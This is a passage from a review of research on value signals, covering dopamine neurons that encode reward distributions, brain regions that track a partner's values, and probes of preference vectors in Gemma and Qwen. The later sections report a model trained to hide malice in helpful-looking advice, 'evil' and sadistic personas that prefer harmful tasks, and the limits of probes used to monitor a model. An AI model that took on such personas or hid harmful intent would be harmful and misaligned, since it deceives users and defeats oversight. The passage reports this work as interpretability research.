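The two cues have the same average reward but different spreads. The last column shows that, under the theory, the same reward can be higher than one unit predicted and lower than another predicted. Even the optimistic unit never predicts more than 9, because it learns only from rewards that occur.

Statisticians call these settling points expectiles. A unit that responds only to the direction of its errors, not their size, settles at a quantile instead. For example, if it adjusts three times as much after each positive error as after each negative one, it settles at the upper quartile, the level that a quarter of rewards exceed. A full set of expectiles or quantiles describes the whole distribution. To account for later rewards, each unit adds the reward just received to a discounted prediction for the next situation,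 sampled from the whole set of units.

### Dopamine neurons that disagree

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested the theory in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) by reanalysing recordings of dopamine neurons in the midbrain of mice. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. Sometimes an odour signalled that water was coming, but not how much.

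A neuron's reversal point is the amount of water at which it switches from firing below its normal rate to firing above it. If every neuron compared the water with the same average, their reversal points would be about the same. Among the 40 neurons, some reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. When a mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 significantly below it. Reversal points from one half of the trials correlated at 0.58 with those from the other half, so the differences weren't just noise.

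The theory also predicts that a neuron that responds more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones will be optimistic, meaning it will have a high reversal point. Dabney and colleagues measured how steeply each neuron's firing changed above and below its reversal point, and the balance between the two slopes predicted the reversal point (p = 0.00008). The relationship also held within the mouse with the most recorded neurons.

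In the second task, odours told five other mice that they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of getting a fixed amount of water. If we count the water as 1, a unit settles at

$$V = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + (1-t)(1-p)}$$

where p is the chance of getting the water. The units should then differ in how they treat the middle cue:

| Unit | 10% cue | 50% cue | 90% cue | Position of the 50% cue between the others |
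|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, t = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 18% of the way up |
| Neutral, t = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Optimistic, t = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 82% |

Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% cue and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones. Chance would produce about 3 such responses in total. Nearby inhibitory neurons, which probably supply the expectation that dopamine neurons compare with the reward, varied in the same way. In one mouse, 12 of 36 inhibitory neurons were optimistic and 11 were pessimistic.

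Finally, Dabney and colleagues tried to recover the distribution of rewards from the neurons. They treated each neuron's reversal point as an expectile and the balance of its slopes as the share t, then searched for the set of rewards that best fitted all 40 pairs. The result had several peaks, much like the actual distribution of water. The match became much worse when they distorted the slopes, so the decoding depended on the relationship between the reversal points and the slopes. The decoding in the second task is weaker evidence, because they couldn't measure the slopes there and had to estimate each neuron's share t from its response to the 50% cue.

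### Other ways to get the same variety

Forty neurons from six mice is a small sample. The experimenters also recorded most of the neurons one at a time, so a neuron might look optimistic because the mouse was thirstier that day. But how eagerly the mice licked before the water came didn't predict how optimistic the neurons were. In the one session where the experimenters recorded four neurons at once, the four also differed significantly from one another.

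A subtler objection comes from simulations by Dabney and colleagues. They gave every simulated neuron the same expectation but a different fixed bias, and let its firing level off at the extremes. To their surprise, noise produced reversal points that differed reliably from neuron to neuron, although the true ones were identical. But the simulated neurons with higher reversal points responded less steeply to positive errors, relative to negative ones, while those in the mice responded more steeply.

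The relationship between slopes and reversal points can be an artefact. If neurons' response curves flatten as rewards grow and the researcher fits straight lines to them, neurons with high reversal points will seem steeper on the positive side. Dabney and colleagues found little sign of flattening in the real neurons; only 6 of 79 tests favoured it. The correlation also survived when they fitted a curve instead of straight lines.

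The choice of time window matters more, because it changes how different the neurons look. The mouse recordings had already appeared in Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, whose title states nearly the opposite conclusion. Eshel and colleagues analysed the first 600 milliseconds after the water arrived, and found that a single response curve, scaled up or down for each neuron, explains 80% of the variation. Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds, when the neurons fire above their baseline rate for every amount of water, and a single curve then explains only 40%. They had a good reason to leave out this early burst, because it makes it hard to find a reversal point. Their main results also held when they extended the end of the window to one second.

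Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024) accept the variety but explain it differently in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*. They asked how a population of neurons should divide up the range of rewards to encode them as precisely as possible. The best arrangement spreads the neurons' midpoints across the range of likely rewards, and the dopamine neurons of mice and macaques resemble it. On this account, the variety helps neurons encode the reward that has just arrived, and needn't be a forecast of possible rewards. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict that the neurons' midpoints will follow the distribution of rewards, and Schütt and colleagues' learning rule closely resembles the distributional one.

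Neurons can also differ in which reward they respond to. *Reward Bases* presents preliminary evidence that some dopamine neurons encode prediction errors for one type of reward more strongly than for another. In an experiment that uses only water, a neuron that responds less strongly to water might just look unusual.

### Optimism in the frontal lobe

Muller, Butler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in monkeys (*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, 2024). The monkeys chose between pairs of pictures that signalled different chances of a fixed reward, and had seen each pair thousands of times. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, 41 of 213 neurons behaved like prediction-error neurons.

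These neurons also differed in optimism. Two different pictures stood for each chance of reward, and neurons' reversal points for the two sets of pictures correlated at 0.41, so the neurons weren't just responding to how a particular picture looked. As in the mice, neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors had higher reversal points. Neurons nearer the front of the region tended to be more optimistic.

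A second experiment tested the learning rule. The pictures changed in value every five to nine trials, so the monkeys had to keep learning. An optimistic neuron should raise its prediction quickly when outcomes are better than predicted and lower it slowly when they are worse. Muller and colleagues fitted four learning models to 94 neurons and tested the models on held-out trials. The best model gave each neuron separate learning rates for positive and negative errors, and separate slopes for its responses to those errors. Estimates of the balance between a neuron's two learning rates correlated at 0.62 between halves of the data.

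The orbitofrontal cortex, the source of much of the evidence for value signals, showed no consistent variety of this kind. This may not mean much, because only 7 of the 140 neurons recorded there counted as prediction-error neurons. Still, the evidence for the distributional account of the frontal lobe comes mainly from one region.

Muller and colleagues' first experiment and the mice's odour task have a further problem, because they varied only the chance of a fixed reward. In such experiments, the average reward determines the whole distribution. The formula for V shows this too, since for a given t the prediction is a curved function of p. If all neurons received the same average and each transformed it by its own fixed curve, their responses to the cues would look the same as if they stored a distribution. The evidence from slopes and learning rates makes this explanation less likely,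 but a better test would change the distribution without changing the average.

### The same average with a different spread

Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, ran that test in the striatum. Mice learned that two odours predicted exactly 4 microlitres of water, two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance, and two predicted no water. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025, but the numbers here come from the preprint.

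The mice licked equally eagerly for the sure 4 microlitres and for the gamble, and their pupils, whiskers, faces and running didn't reliably differ between the two. If the mice had preferred the gamble, a neuron could have responded differently to the two odours because the gamble had a higher subjective value, without representing the spread of rewards.

Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. The main direction in which activity varied separated water from no water and accounted for 73% of the differences between odours. The second separated the gamble from the sure amount and accounted for about 10%. To check that the second difference wasn't just a response to particular smells, they trained a decoder to tell one gamble odour from one sure odour, then tested it on the other two. It did better than chance, so the striatum represents something that the two gamble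 odours share.

The researchers searched for single neurons that encode the spread and found fewer than they would expect from responses to the odours alone. The information was in the pattern across the population, so that search alone would have missed it.

Before the mice learned the task, the researchers also used a toxin to kill dopamine neurons that supply one side of the striatum. Neural activity on that side still distinguished water from no water, but distinguished the gamble from the sure amount less well. Learning about the spread of rewards therefore seems to need dopamine more than learning about the average does. But the toxin didn't kill all the dopamine neurons, and information about the average could also have come from the undamaged side.

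The researchers also propose how the brain might keep optimistic and pessimistic predictions apart. The striatum has two main types of output neuron, which carry different dopamine receptors, D1 and D2, and change their connections in opposite directions when dopamine rises. Calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow, suggested that D1 neurons mostly represent the better outcomes in a distribution and D2 neurons the worse ones.

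An imbalance between such channels would distort an animal's expectations. In the example with rewards of 1 or 9, silencing the optimistic unit would lower the average prediction from 5 to 3.4 but leave the prediction for the sure 5 unchanged. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) proposes that depression involves a similar imbalance, in which the brain inhibits some dopamine neurons and leaves mainly pessimistic ones active.

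Biswas and Shabel (2026) provide some related evidence in *Dopaminergic signatures of state and trait-like pessimism in mice*. Mice that tended to interpret an ambiguous cue pessimistically had larger dopamine responses when a reward failed to arrive. When a mouse was pessimistic only on a particular trial, the balance shifted towards positive responses instead. The first result fits the idea that a pessimist learns more from disappointments, but it concerns differences between mice, not between neurons within a mouse.

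### When the reward will come

The average also doesn't show when a reward will arrive. A unit with a discount factor of 0.5 per step gives the same value, 0.5, to a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 4 after three steps. A second unit with a discount factor of 0.9 gives them values of 0.9 and 2.92. The ratio between the two units' values is 1.8 for a reward one step away and 5.83 for a reward three steps away, whatever the reward's size. Someone reading both units could therefore work out the delay from the ratio, and then the size.

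*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine neurons differ in how much a delay to reward weakens their response. Mice smelled one of four odours, which signalled that water would come after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. A change on a screen marked the start of each trial, so that the neurons' response to the odour would reflect its value more than its sudden arrival. Some of the 50 neurons analysed responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others responded almost as strongly to odours for longer delays.

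The researchers estimated a discount factor for each neuron from half the trials and used the neurons' responses on the other half to decode when the water would come. For three of the four delays, this worked better than assuming the same discount factor for every neuron. The decoding failed when they shuffled the discount factors among the neurons.

In a second task, mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward. The dopamine signal rose steadily in some neurons, fell in others, and did both in some. Different discount factors could explain all three patterns. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, discount factors in one task correlated at 0.45 with those in the other. A neuron's discount factor therefore seems to be partly a lasting property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports a related pattern in rats, where dopamine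 signals have longer time horizons in the lower striatum than in the upper, outer part.

These findings may also explain why people and animals discount steeply at first and then more slowly, as in the hyperbolic formula that Kable and Glimcher's participants followed, while reinforcement learning usually discounts by a constant fraction per step. Averaging units with different constant discount factors gives a similar result. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the average value of a reward falls by 30% over the first step, 24% over the second and 19% over the third. Masset and colleagues found that constant-fraction discounting fitted single neurons better than the hyperbolic formula did. However, the neurons' discount factors didn't correlate with the mice's own discounting, which the researchers measured from how fast the mice licked before the water came.

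In the same issue of *Nature*, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on both the size and timing of reward. It proposes that dopamine neurons together represent which amounts of reward are likely at which times. In the thesis behind the paper, Sousa (2024) calls the corresponding learning method time-magnitude reinforcement learning. The neural sample is again small. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified neurons from six animals, and two of the animals contributed 29 of the neurons.

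### What averaging hides

Some of this variety was in the data long before anyone looked for a distribution. According to Dabney and colleagues, researchers in several earlier studies had noticed that dopamine neurons differ in how they weigh positive and negative errors, but treated the differences as incidental, as measurement error or as a problem for the theory. The differences appear only in a footnote in one of the first studies of how these neurons respond to probability. Masset told Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology that variability in discounting "was previously thought to be noise."

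The usual methods can make a distribution of values look like a single number. A researcher who regresses activity on expected reward will find that both optimistic and pessimistic neurons fire more as the average rises, and will count both as value neurons. Averaging their firing then cancels the differences between them. A decoder trained to predict the average removes those differences more efficiently, because it learns weights that give the same output for a sure 5 and for an even gamble between 1 and 9, so it could be perfectly accurate about the average and reveal nothing about the spread.

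It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read noise as a stored distribution, since any group of noisy neurons will look varied. The brain studies are convincing to the extent that the variety reappeared in new trials, carried over to new cues, and predicted something else about the same neurons. Lowet and colleagues' comparison of a sure amount and a gamble remains the most direct evidence, because the two had the same average and the animals' behaviour did not distinguish them.

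### Networks that output a distribution

Some artificial agents are designed to store value as a distribution. A deep Q-network, an early type of game-playing agent, outputs one action value for each move. In 2017, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos replaced each single value with a distribution of returns (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Their agent, C51, has 51 fixed levels of return and learns the probability of each. Quantile networks, which followed soon afterwards, instead fix the probabilities and learn the corresponding returns.

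Dabney and colleagues' 2020 paper used a network of the second kind on 57 Atari games, with 200 predictions for each move, from very pessimistic to very optimistic. Distributional methods of this sort can double an agent's performance or more, even though the agent uses only the average of each move's predictions to choose between moves. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020), the benefit appears in deep networks but not in simpler learners, partly because predicting a distribution makes a network learn better internal representations.

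In a small experiment by Dabney and colleagues, networks saw a picture of either a dog or a bird and had to predict the reward. Dogs led to −1 or +3 with equal chance, and birds always led to +1, so the average was 1 for both. A network that learned only the average didn't need to tell dogs from birds and didn't learn to, but a network that learned the full distribution of rewards learned to tell them apart. When dogs began to bring +3 every time, the distributional network learned the new reward much faster. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships at the moment of the change, so it came mostly from what the network had learned about the animals.

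These agents are also useful for testing methods of reading value. A researcher can restart a game from the same position hundreds of times, let the agent play on, and record the returns. Those returns approximate the true distribution for the agent's current policy, which nobody can obtain for a mouse. The researcher can then compare this distribution with the agent's own output and with what a probe recovers from the hidden layers. An agent trained to predict only the average return would serve as the control.

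Even here, a distribution in the output wouldn't show that individual hidden units encode optimistic or pessimistic value estimates. The designers built the distribution into the last layer, and earlier layers could store the same information in another form, such as an average and a measure of risk.

### What a test in a language model would need

Xu and colleagues' value neurons can't settle whether a language model represents a distribution. Their reward is all-or-nothing, like the water in the mice's odour task, so the chance of success already describes the whole distribution. The expectile formula makes this exact:

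$$\ln\frac{V}{1-V} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

An optimistic unit's estimate of the log-odds of success would equal a neutral unit's estimate plus a constant. When the chance of success is 50%, an optimistic unit with t = 0.9 would output 0.9, but nobody could distinguish that output from a single value estimate with an offset.

A useful test would therefore need prospects with equal averages and different spreads, as in the experiment on mice. In a text maze like the one Li and colleagues used, one symbol could lead to a tile that is always worth 0 points, and another to a tile worth +15 or −15 with equal chance. The model should learn the outcomes by experience, because if the prompt described them, a probe could detect the words "either" and "or" instead. If each prospect had two symbols, a researcher could train the probe on one symbol from each prospect and test it on the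 other two.

As with the mice, the researcher would also have to check that the model doesn't prefer one prospect to the other. If it does, the researcher could raise or lower the sure reward until the model chooses each prospect half the time.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, raise the same issue. Suppose every human judge would rate one answer 5 out of 10, while half would rate another answer 1 and the other half 9. A reward model that outputs the average rating gives both answers a 5, and learning to predict that score would not teach a probe to distinguish agreement from disagreement among the judges.

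## Whose value is being represented?

The experiments described so far mostly assume that a value signal in someone's brain reflects what things are worth to that person. But people also work out what things are worth to others, for example when they choose a present or guess what a buyer would pay for a house. A signal that follows an option's value could reflect its value to the person in the scanner, to someone else, or to whoever the choice is for.

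### Choosing for an impatient partner

Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, separated these possibilities. They screened 87 people and paired the ten most patient with the ten least patient. Each participant learned by trial and error how their partner chose between a small sum of money soon and a larger sum later. In the scanner, participants chose for themselves in some blocks of trials and for their partner in others. The researchers paid out one random choice of each kind, so choosing for the partner had real consequences.

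The researchers looked for activity that followed the gap in value between the preferred option and the other one. An invented example shows why it helps to pair people with opposite tastes. Suppose the choice is between $20 now and $40 later, and hyperbolic discounting gives the value of the $40, with k = 0.01 for the patient person and 0.03 for the impatient one:

| Delay | Value of the $40 to the patient person | Gap | Value of the $40 to the impatient person | Gap |
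|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $30.8 | 10.8 | $21.1 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | $25.0 | 5.0 | $14.3 | 5.7 |
| 120 days | $18.2 | 1.8 | $8.7 | 11.3 |

As the delay grows, the gap shrinks for the patient person and widens for the impatient one, so activity can't follow both gaps. In the real experiment, the two people's gaps were almost uncorrelated.

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the participant's values when they chose for themselves and the partner's values when they chose for the partner. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up on the midline, followed whichever person's values were irrelevant to the choice. Neither region always followed the same person's values. Nicolle and colleagues call the relevant values "executed" and the irrelevant ones "modeled". Across five points from the bottom of the midline to the top, activity shifted from executed to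 modeled values (p < 0.00001), with no significant shift from one person's values to the other's (p > 0.30). To avoid selecting and testing peaks of activity on the same data, they located the peaks in one kind of block and tested them in the other.

Generosity doesn't easily explain the result. If the ventromedial signal followed the partner's values only because people enjoy helping, it should still have reflected the participants' own preferences, but it didn't do so significantly when they chose for the partner.

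This makes it hard to infer the subject's own value from a region's activity. In most experiments, people choose only for themselves, so their own values always guide the choice. If a person then chose for a partner, a readout calibrated on such scans would start to follow the partner's values, and nothing in the readout would reveal the change.

The evidence for modelled values is weaker than the evidence for executed ones. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019) ran a very similar task with 20 people and found no sign of the irrelevant person's values in their main analysis. A signal appeared only when they copied the earlier analysis, which treats the values of the chosen and unchosen options as separate terms, and it was further back in the brain than in the earlier study. A decoder trained on dorsomedial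 activity during people's own choices could distinguish large from small value gaps when the same people chose for someone else, and one trained on choices for someone else could do so for their own choices. But a small gap also makes a decision harder, and Piva and colleagues accept that the region might track how much mental control a choice needs.

Single neurons can also respond to value for more than one individual. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* (Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues, 2019), two monkeys took turns choosing between pictures that brought rewards with different probabilities. Each monkey had its own set of pictures until the researchers swapped the sets. Of 205 neurons recorded in the amygdala, 127 followed the value of pictures, and 46 did so for the partner's pictures before the recorded monkey had earned anything from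 them. A decoder trained on the partner's turns before the swap could read the recorded monkey's own values afterwards. However, both monkeys wanted the same reward, so a picture that was good for one was good for the other. The neurons may have encoded what a picture could bring the observer rather than what it was worth to the partner. The activity of separate "simulation neurons" predicted which picture the partner would choose.

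Some signals do seem tied to the self. *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions* describes recordings by Chang and colleagues in which neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex signalled the rewards the monkey itself received. Those neurons responded to outcomes, though, and an animal can register its own reward without having to choose on another's behalf.

### A network trained on everyone's preferences

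A person who chooses for a partner still has preferences of their own, but it's less clear that a language model does. It learns to predict text by and about a huge number of people, and representing what a character likes helps it predict what a vegetarian will order or what a villain will do next. Developers then train the model to write as a helpful assistant, its default persona, but a short prompt can make it write as someone else. A value signal inside the network could therefore belong to the assistant, to another character, or to whichever character is currently making the choice.

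Gilg and colleagues designed their study of the preference vector around this question. The 6,000 tasks that they offered in pairs to Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. To turn the choices into utilities, they treated the appeal of each task as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

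Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the fitted means are the utilities. If task A has a mean of 1, task B has a mean of 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose A 92% of the time.

The linear probe read the activations around the end of the user's message. Its predictions for unseen tasks correlated with the utilities at 0.94 in Qwen and 0.87 in Gemma. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations for that topic's tasks were still 0.87 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. The comparison probe used a text encoder that represents only what a text is about, and the linear probe's lead over it was larger for new topics.

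### Changing the character and keeping the task

If the vector follows preferences and not just content, the probe's score for a task should change when the character's tastes change. In one test of this, Gilg and colleagues gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests, so that the character either loved or hated something such as talks about AI. They compared how much the change raised the probe's score for each of 50 tasks. The score for the task that matched the interest rose the most in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

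They also used a much more extreme character, an "evil" persona who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a reply that fulfilled each request, and measured the probe's output at the end of the reply. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma:

| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
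|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector scored harmless tasks higher under the assistant persona and harmful tasks higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's scores moved in the same direction but didn't change sign, so the character description doesn't seem to account for the whole effect.

This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero but didn't change sign. The text encoder's scores for true and false statements also swapped when a prompt told the model to lie, so a change of sign doesn't by itself prove that a signal represents preferences.

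### Predicting another persona's choices

A stronger test compares the probe's predictions with what each persona chooses. Gilg and colleagues measured utilities separately for the assistant and six personas that they prompted Gemma to adopt: the evil one, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. If the probe tracked only the assistant's preferences, its predictions for the evil persona should have had a slightly negative correlation with that persona's utilities. Instead, the correlation was +0.243.

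In all 42 combinations of one persona for training and another for testing, the probe also predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. The personas therefore seem to represent preferences in partly the same way.

They share only part of it, because the probes' predictions also reflected the preferences of the persona they were trained on. Across the 30 combinations without the assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona making the choices, but at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker would typically produce a ranking closer to the mathematician's than to the slacker's.

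Some people think a single underlying agent plays all of a model's personas. If that agent resembled the assistant, the predictions should lean towards the assistant's tastes whichever personas were involved. Gilg and colleagues tested this by removing the influence of the training persona and the active one. What remained was most similar to the mathematician's utilities, with the assistant's, Aura's and the strategist's close behind, so the assistant did not stand out. This test would not have detected an underlying agent whose tastes were quite different from the assistant's.

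More than one direction carries information about the personas. When the researchers removed the preference vector from the activations and trained a second probe on what was left, the new probe's direction predicted the personas' utilities almost as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the preference vector.

### Steering the characters

Gilg and colleagues also added the preference vector to the activations for one task in the prompt and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, varying the strength of this intervention moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect. The same vector, trained only on the assistant, moved that probability from about 5% to 95% on average across the six personas.

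The evil persona chose a harmless task when the researchers added the vector to that task. This counts against the idea that the vector only represents obedience to the persona prompt. If it did, strengthening it should have pushed the evil persona towards harmful tasks wherever the researchers applied it.

When the researchers instead steered whole answers to open questions about the character itself, the evil persona became more evil. Its score from an AI judge rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. The direction's effect therefore depends on the active character, and the direction doesn't stand for good or evil as such.

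Two results in the appendices limit these findings. In Qwen, steering had essentially no effect. The largest change in the probability of choosing a task was 6 percentage points across six layers, compared with 94 points in Gemma, and much stronger steering didn't produce a clear trend. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. When the researchers removed the vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction changed more of them.

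### Characters trained into the weights

Prompting a network to adopt a persona doesn't change its weights, so it's not very surprising that two prompted personas share some internal mechanisms. Training a character into the weights is a harder test of whether this sharing persists, and the results so far conflict.

Gilg and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to be, for example, sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. A probe trained on the original model predicted these characters' utilities better than the original model's own utilities did. For a version trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, the probe's predictions correlated with the version's utilities at 0.25, while the original model's utilities correlated with them at −0.14. The probe's figures use the best of five layers for each character, which probably overstates its accuracy.

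Researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights. A probe trained on this character predicted its utilities at 0.71, so it had preferences that a probe could find. But the assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at 0.05. The experiments differed in model, character and training method, so we can't tell which difference caused the transfer to fail.

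### Emotions without an owner

The same question about ownership applies to the emotion vectors that Anthropic's researchers extracted from stories. According to Williams, the researchers found that Claude uses one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party in the conversation. It uses the same two sets whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The vectors that are active when the assistant expresses sadness are also active when a user asks it to play someone sad.

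Williams argues that this is evidence against treating the vectors as the model's own emotional states. Being in pain is different from believing that a friend is in pain or playing someone in pain. A signal that works the same way for every speaker looks more like a belief about how a character feels, even when that character is the assistant.

Williams acknowledges that the argument isn't conclusive. People probably also use overlapping brain mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's, and something outside the emotion vectors could mark some states as the model's own. In the experiment on value by Nicolle and colleagues, the same part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the participant's values and the partner's, yet the participants clearly had preferences of their own. So when a system reuses a signal in this way, the signal alone can't show whose value it represents,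 but the system may still have values of its own.

Others reply that any mental states would belong to the personas rather than to the network that produces them. On that view, a state that changes with the persona could still belong to it. Williams leans towards the view that models are role-playing, partly because a small set of directions seems to control which character a model plays. This seems less like how human personalities work than like an actor keeping a particular role in mind.

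To test for role-play, Williams suggests steering a model towards different characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent, and checking whether its apparent pleasure in abstract debate changes. An experiment closer to the one on patient and impatient partners would keep the character fixed. Researchers could ask the assistant to choose tasks for a user with opposite tastes, then to choose for itself while the description of the user stays in the prompt. If the preference vector matched the user's tastes only in the first case, it would represent the values that guide the current choice, as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seemed to. Researchers could then look for another direction that represents the assistant's own tastes while it chooses for the user.

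### Using one persona's probe on another

In Gemma, a probe trained on the assistant gives some information about what a prompted persona prefers, and more than the assistant's own preferences would, though the amount can be small. The correlation for the evil persona is 0.243. If utilities and predictions follow normal distributions, the probe would put two random tasks in the right order for that persona about 58% of the time, compared with 83% for the assistant and 50% by chance.

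The probe can't be used to compare how strongly two personas want a task. The researchers fitted each persona's utilities separately, so the scales may have different zero points and units. A score of 2 under the assistant and 1 under the evil persona doesn't mean that the assistant wants the task more, let alone twice as much.

A failed prediction doesn't show that a character has no preferences, since the sadist in Qwen had preferences that its own probe could read. Anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model therefore needs to check it against choices made by the active character. Training the probe on a wider range of characters helps. Gilg and colleagues raised the average correlation for a persona left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71 by spreading 2,000 training tasks across four personas instead of drawing them all from one.

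## Does the signal drive behaviour?

A probe that predicts a persona's choices shows that the network contains information about them, but not that the network uses this information to choose. Researchers can make three different claims about a value signal:

- **Decoding:** an observer can predict value from the signal.
- **Influence:** changing the signal changes behaviour.
- **Dependence:** normal behaviour relies on the signal and suffers without it.

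A signal can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. A car's speedometer predicts the car's speed, but moving the needle by hand won't make the car go faster. Pushing the car will make it go faster, but that isn't how cars normally move.

Recordings and scans can test only whether value can be decoded from brain activity. To test whether that activity influences behaviour, and whether behaviour depends on it, researchers have to stimulate or silence the brain region. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the results of these two kinds of experiment have seemed to conflict.

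### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

The neurons that track one juice are mixed in with those that track another, so an electrode can't excite only one group. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) worked around this by using the fact that the cells adjust to the range of values on offer. When the range is wide, each extra spike represents a larger increase in value.

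Suppose a weak current adds 2 spikes per second to cells whose firing rates vary by 20 spikes per second across the full range of values. If juice A's value runs from 0 to 10 in that session and juice B's from 0 to 4, the extra spikes add 1 unit to A's apparent value and only 0.4 to B's. The current should therefore tip choices towards A.

Two monkeys chose between juices while a current of 50 microamperes flowed for one second in about half the trials. Across sessions, choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range of values. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was modest, about 0.34, but the controls were good. In 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, the researchers changed only the amounts on offer, keeping the same juices and electrode position, and choices still tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The monkeys also responded faster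 under stimulation, as they normally do when the chosen offer is worth more.

Strong currents, of 100 microamperes or more, had a different effect. In this experiment, the offers appeared one after the other. Current during either offer pushed choices towards the other one, as if it had disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen. Current during the second offer, when the monkey could start comparing the two, also made choices more variable. Weak current doesn't always change values, however. In the follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, it disrupted only the comparison.

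The weak-current result is good evidence that the signal influences choices. Stimulation can't establish that choices depend on it, although WashU Medicine, part of the researchers' university, called these values "a necessary part of making a choice". Even the strong current injected a disruptive signal into a working region, which can spoil a decision that other regions could have made if this one had been inactive.

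### Silencing it in rats

*Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2017) tested whether rats' choices depend on the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex. A virus made neurons there produce a light-sensitive protein, and light from an optical fibre then switched the neurons off. The rats chose between different numbers of pellets in two flavours, much as the monkeys chose between juices, and silencing the region did not affect their choices. The same method did disrupt the rats' ability to adjust their responses to a cue after the food it predicted had lost its value.

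Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the part of the orbitofrontal cortex nearer the midline and again found no effect, although their test could have detected a change of about a tenth in the rats' exchange rate between flavours. This makes it less likely that the earlier researchers found no effect because they had silenced the wrong part.

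The region mattered when the rats had to take new information into account. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2019), the same group fed rats one of the two pellets before the test. Rats normally then chose that pellet less often if it was the one they liked less, and more often if it was their favourite. Their choices followed this pattern in 19 of 24 control sessions, but in only 10 of 23 sessions when the outer orbitofrontal cortex was silenced.

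Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, then tested two kinds of novelty separately. When rats met new quantities of a familiar pair of pellets, they chose as consistently as before, whether or not the outer region was silenced, so they hadn't just memorised a response to each display. When they met a new pair of familiar pellets, even untreated rats needed about 44 trials to settle on a stable preference. Silencing the outer region made these early choices more erratic and moved them further from the rats' later preferences. After two more days of experience with the pair, silencing the region no longer had any detectable effect.

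### Species, method or practice?

The result was different in mice. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence the corresponding area in seven mice that were choosing between water and sugar water. In every mouse, choices became more variable and the exchange rate between the two drinks shifted erratically from session to session. The light had no such effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein needed for the silencing.

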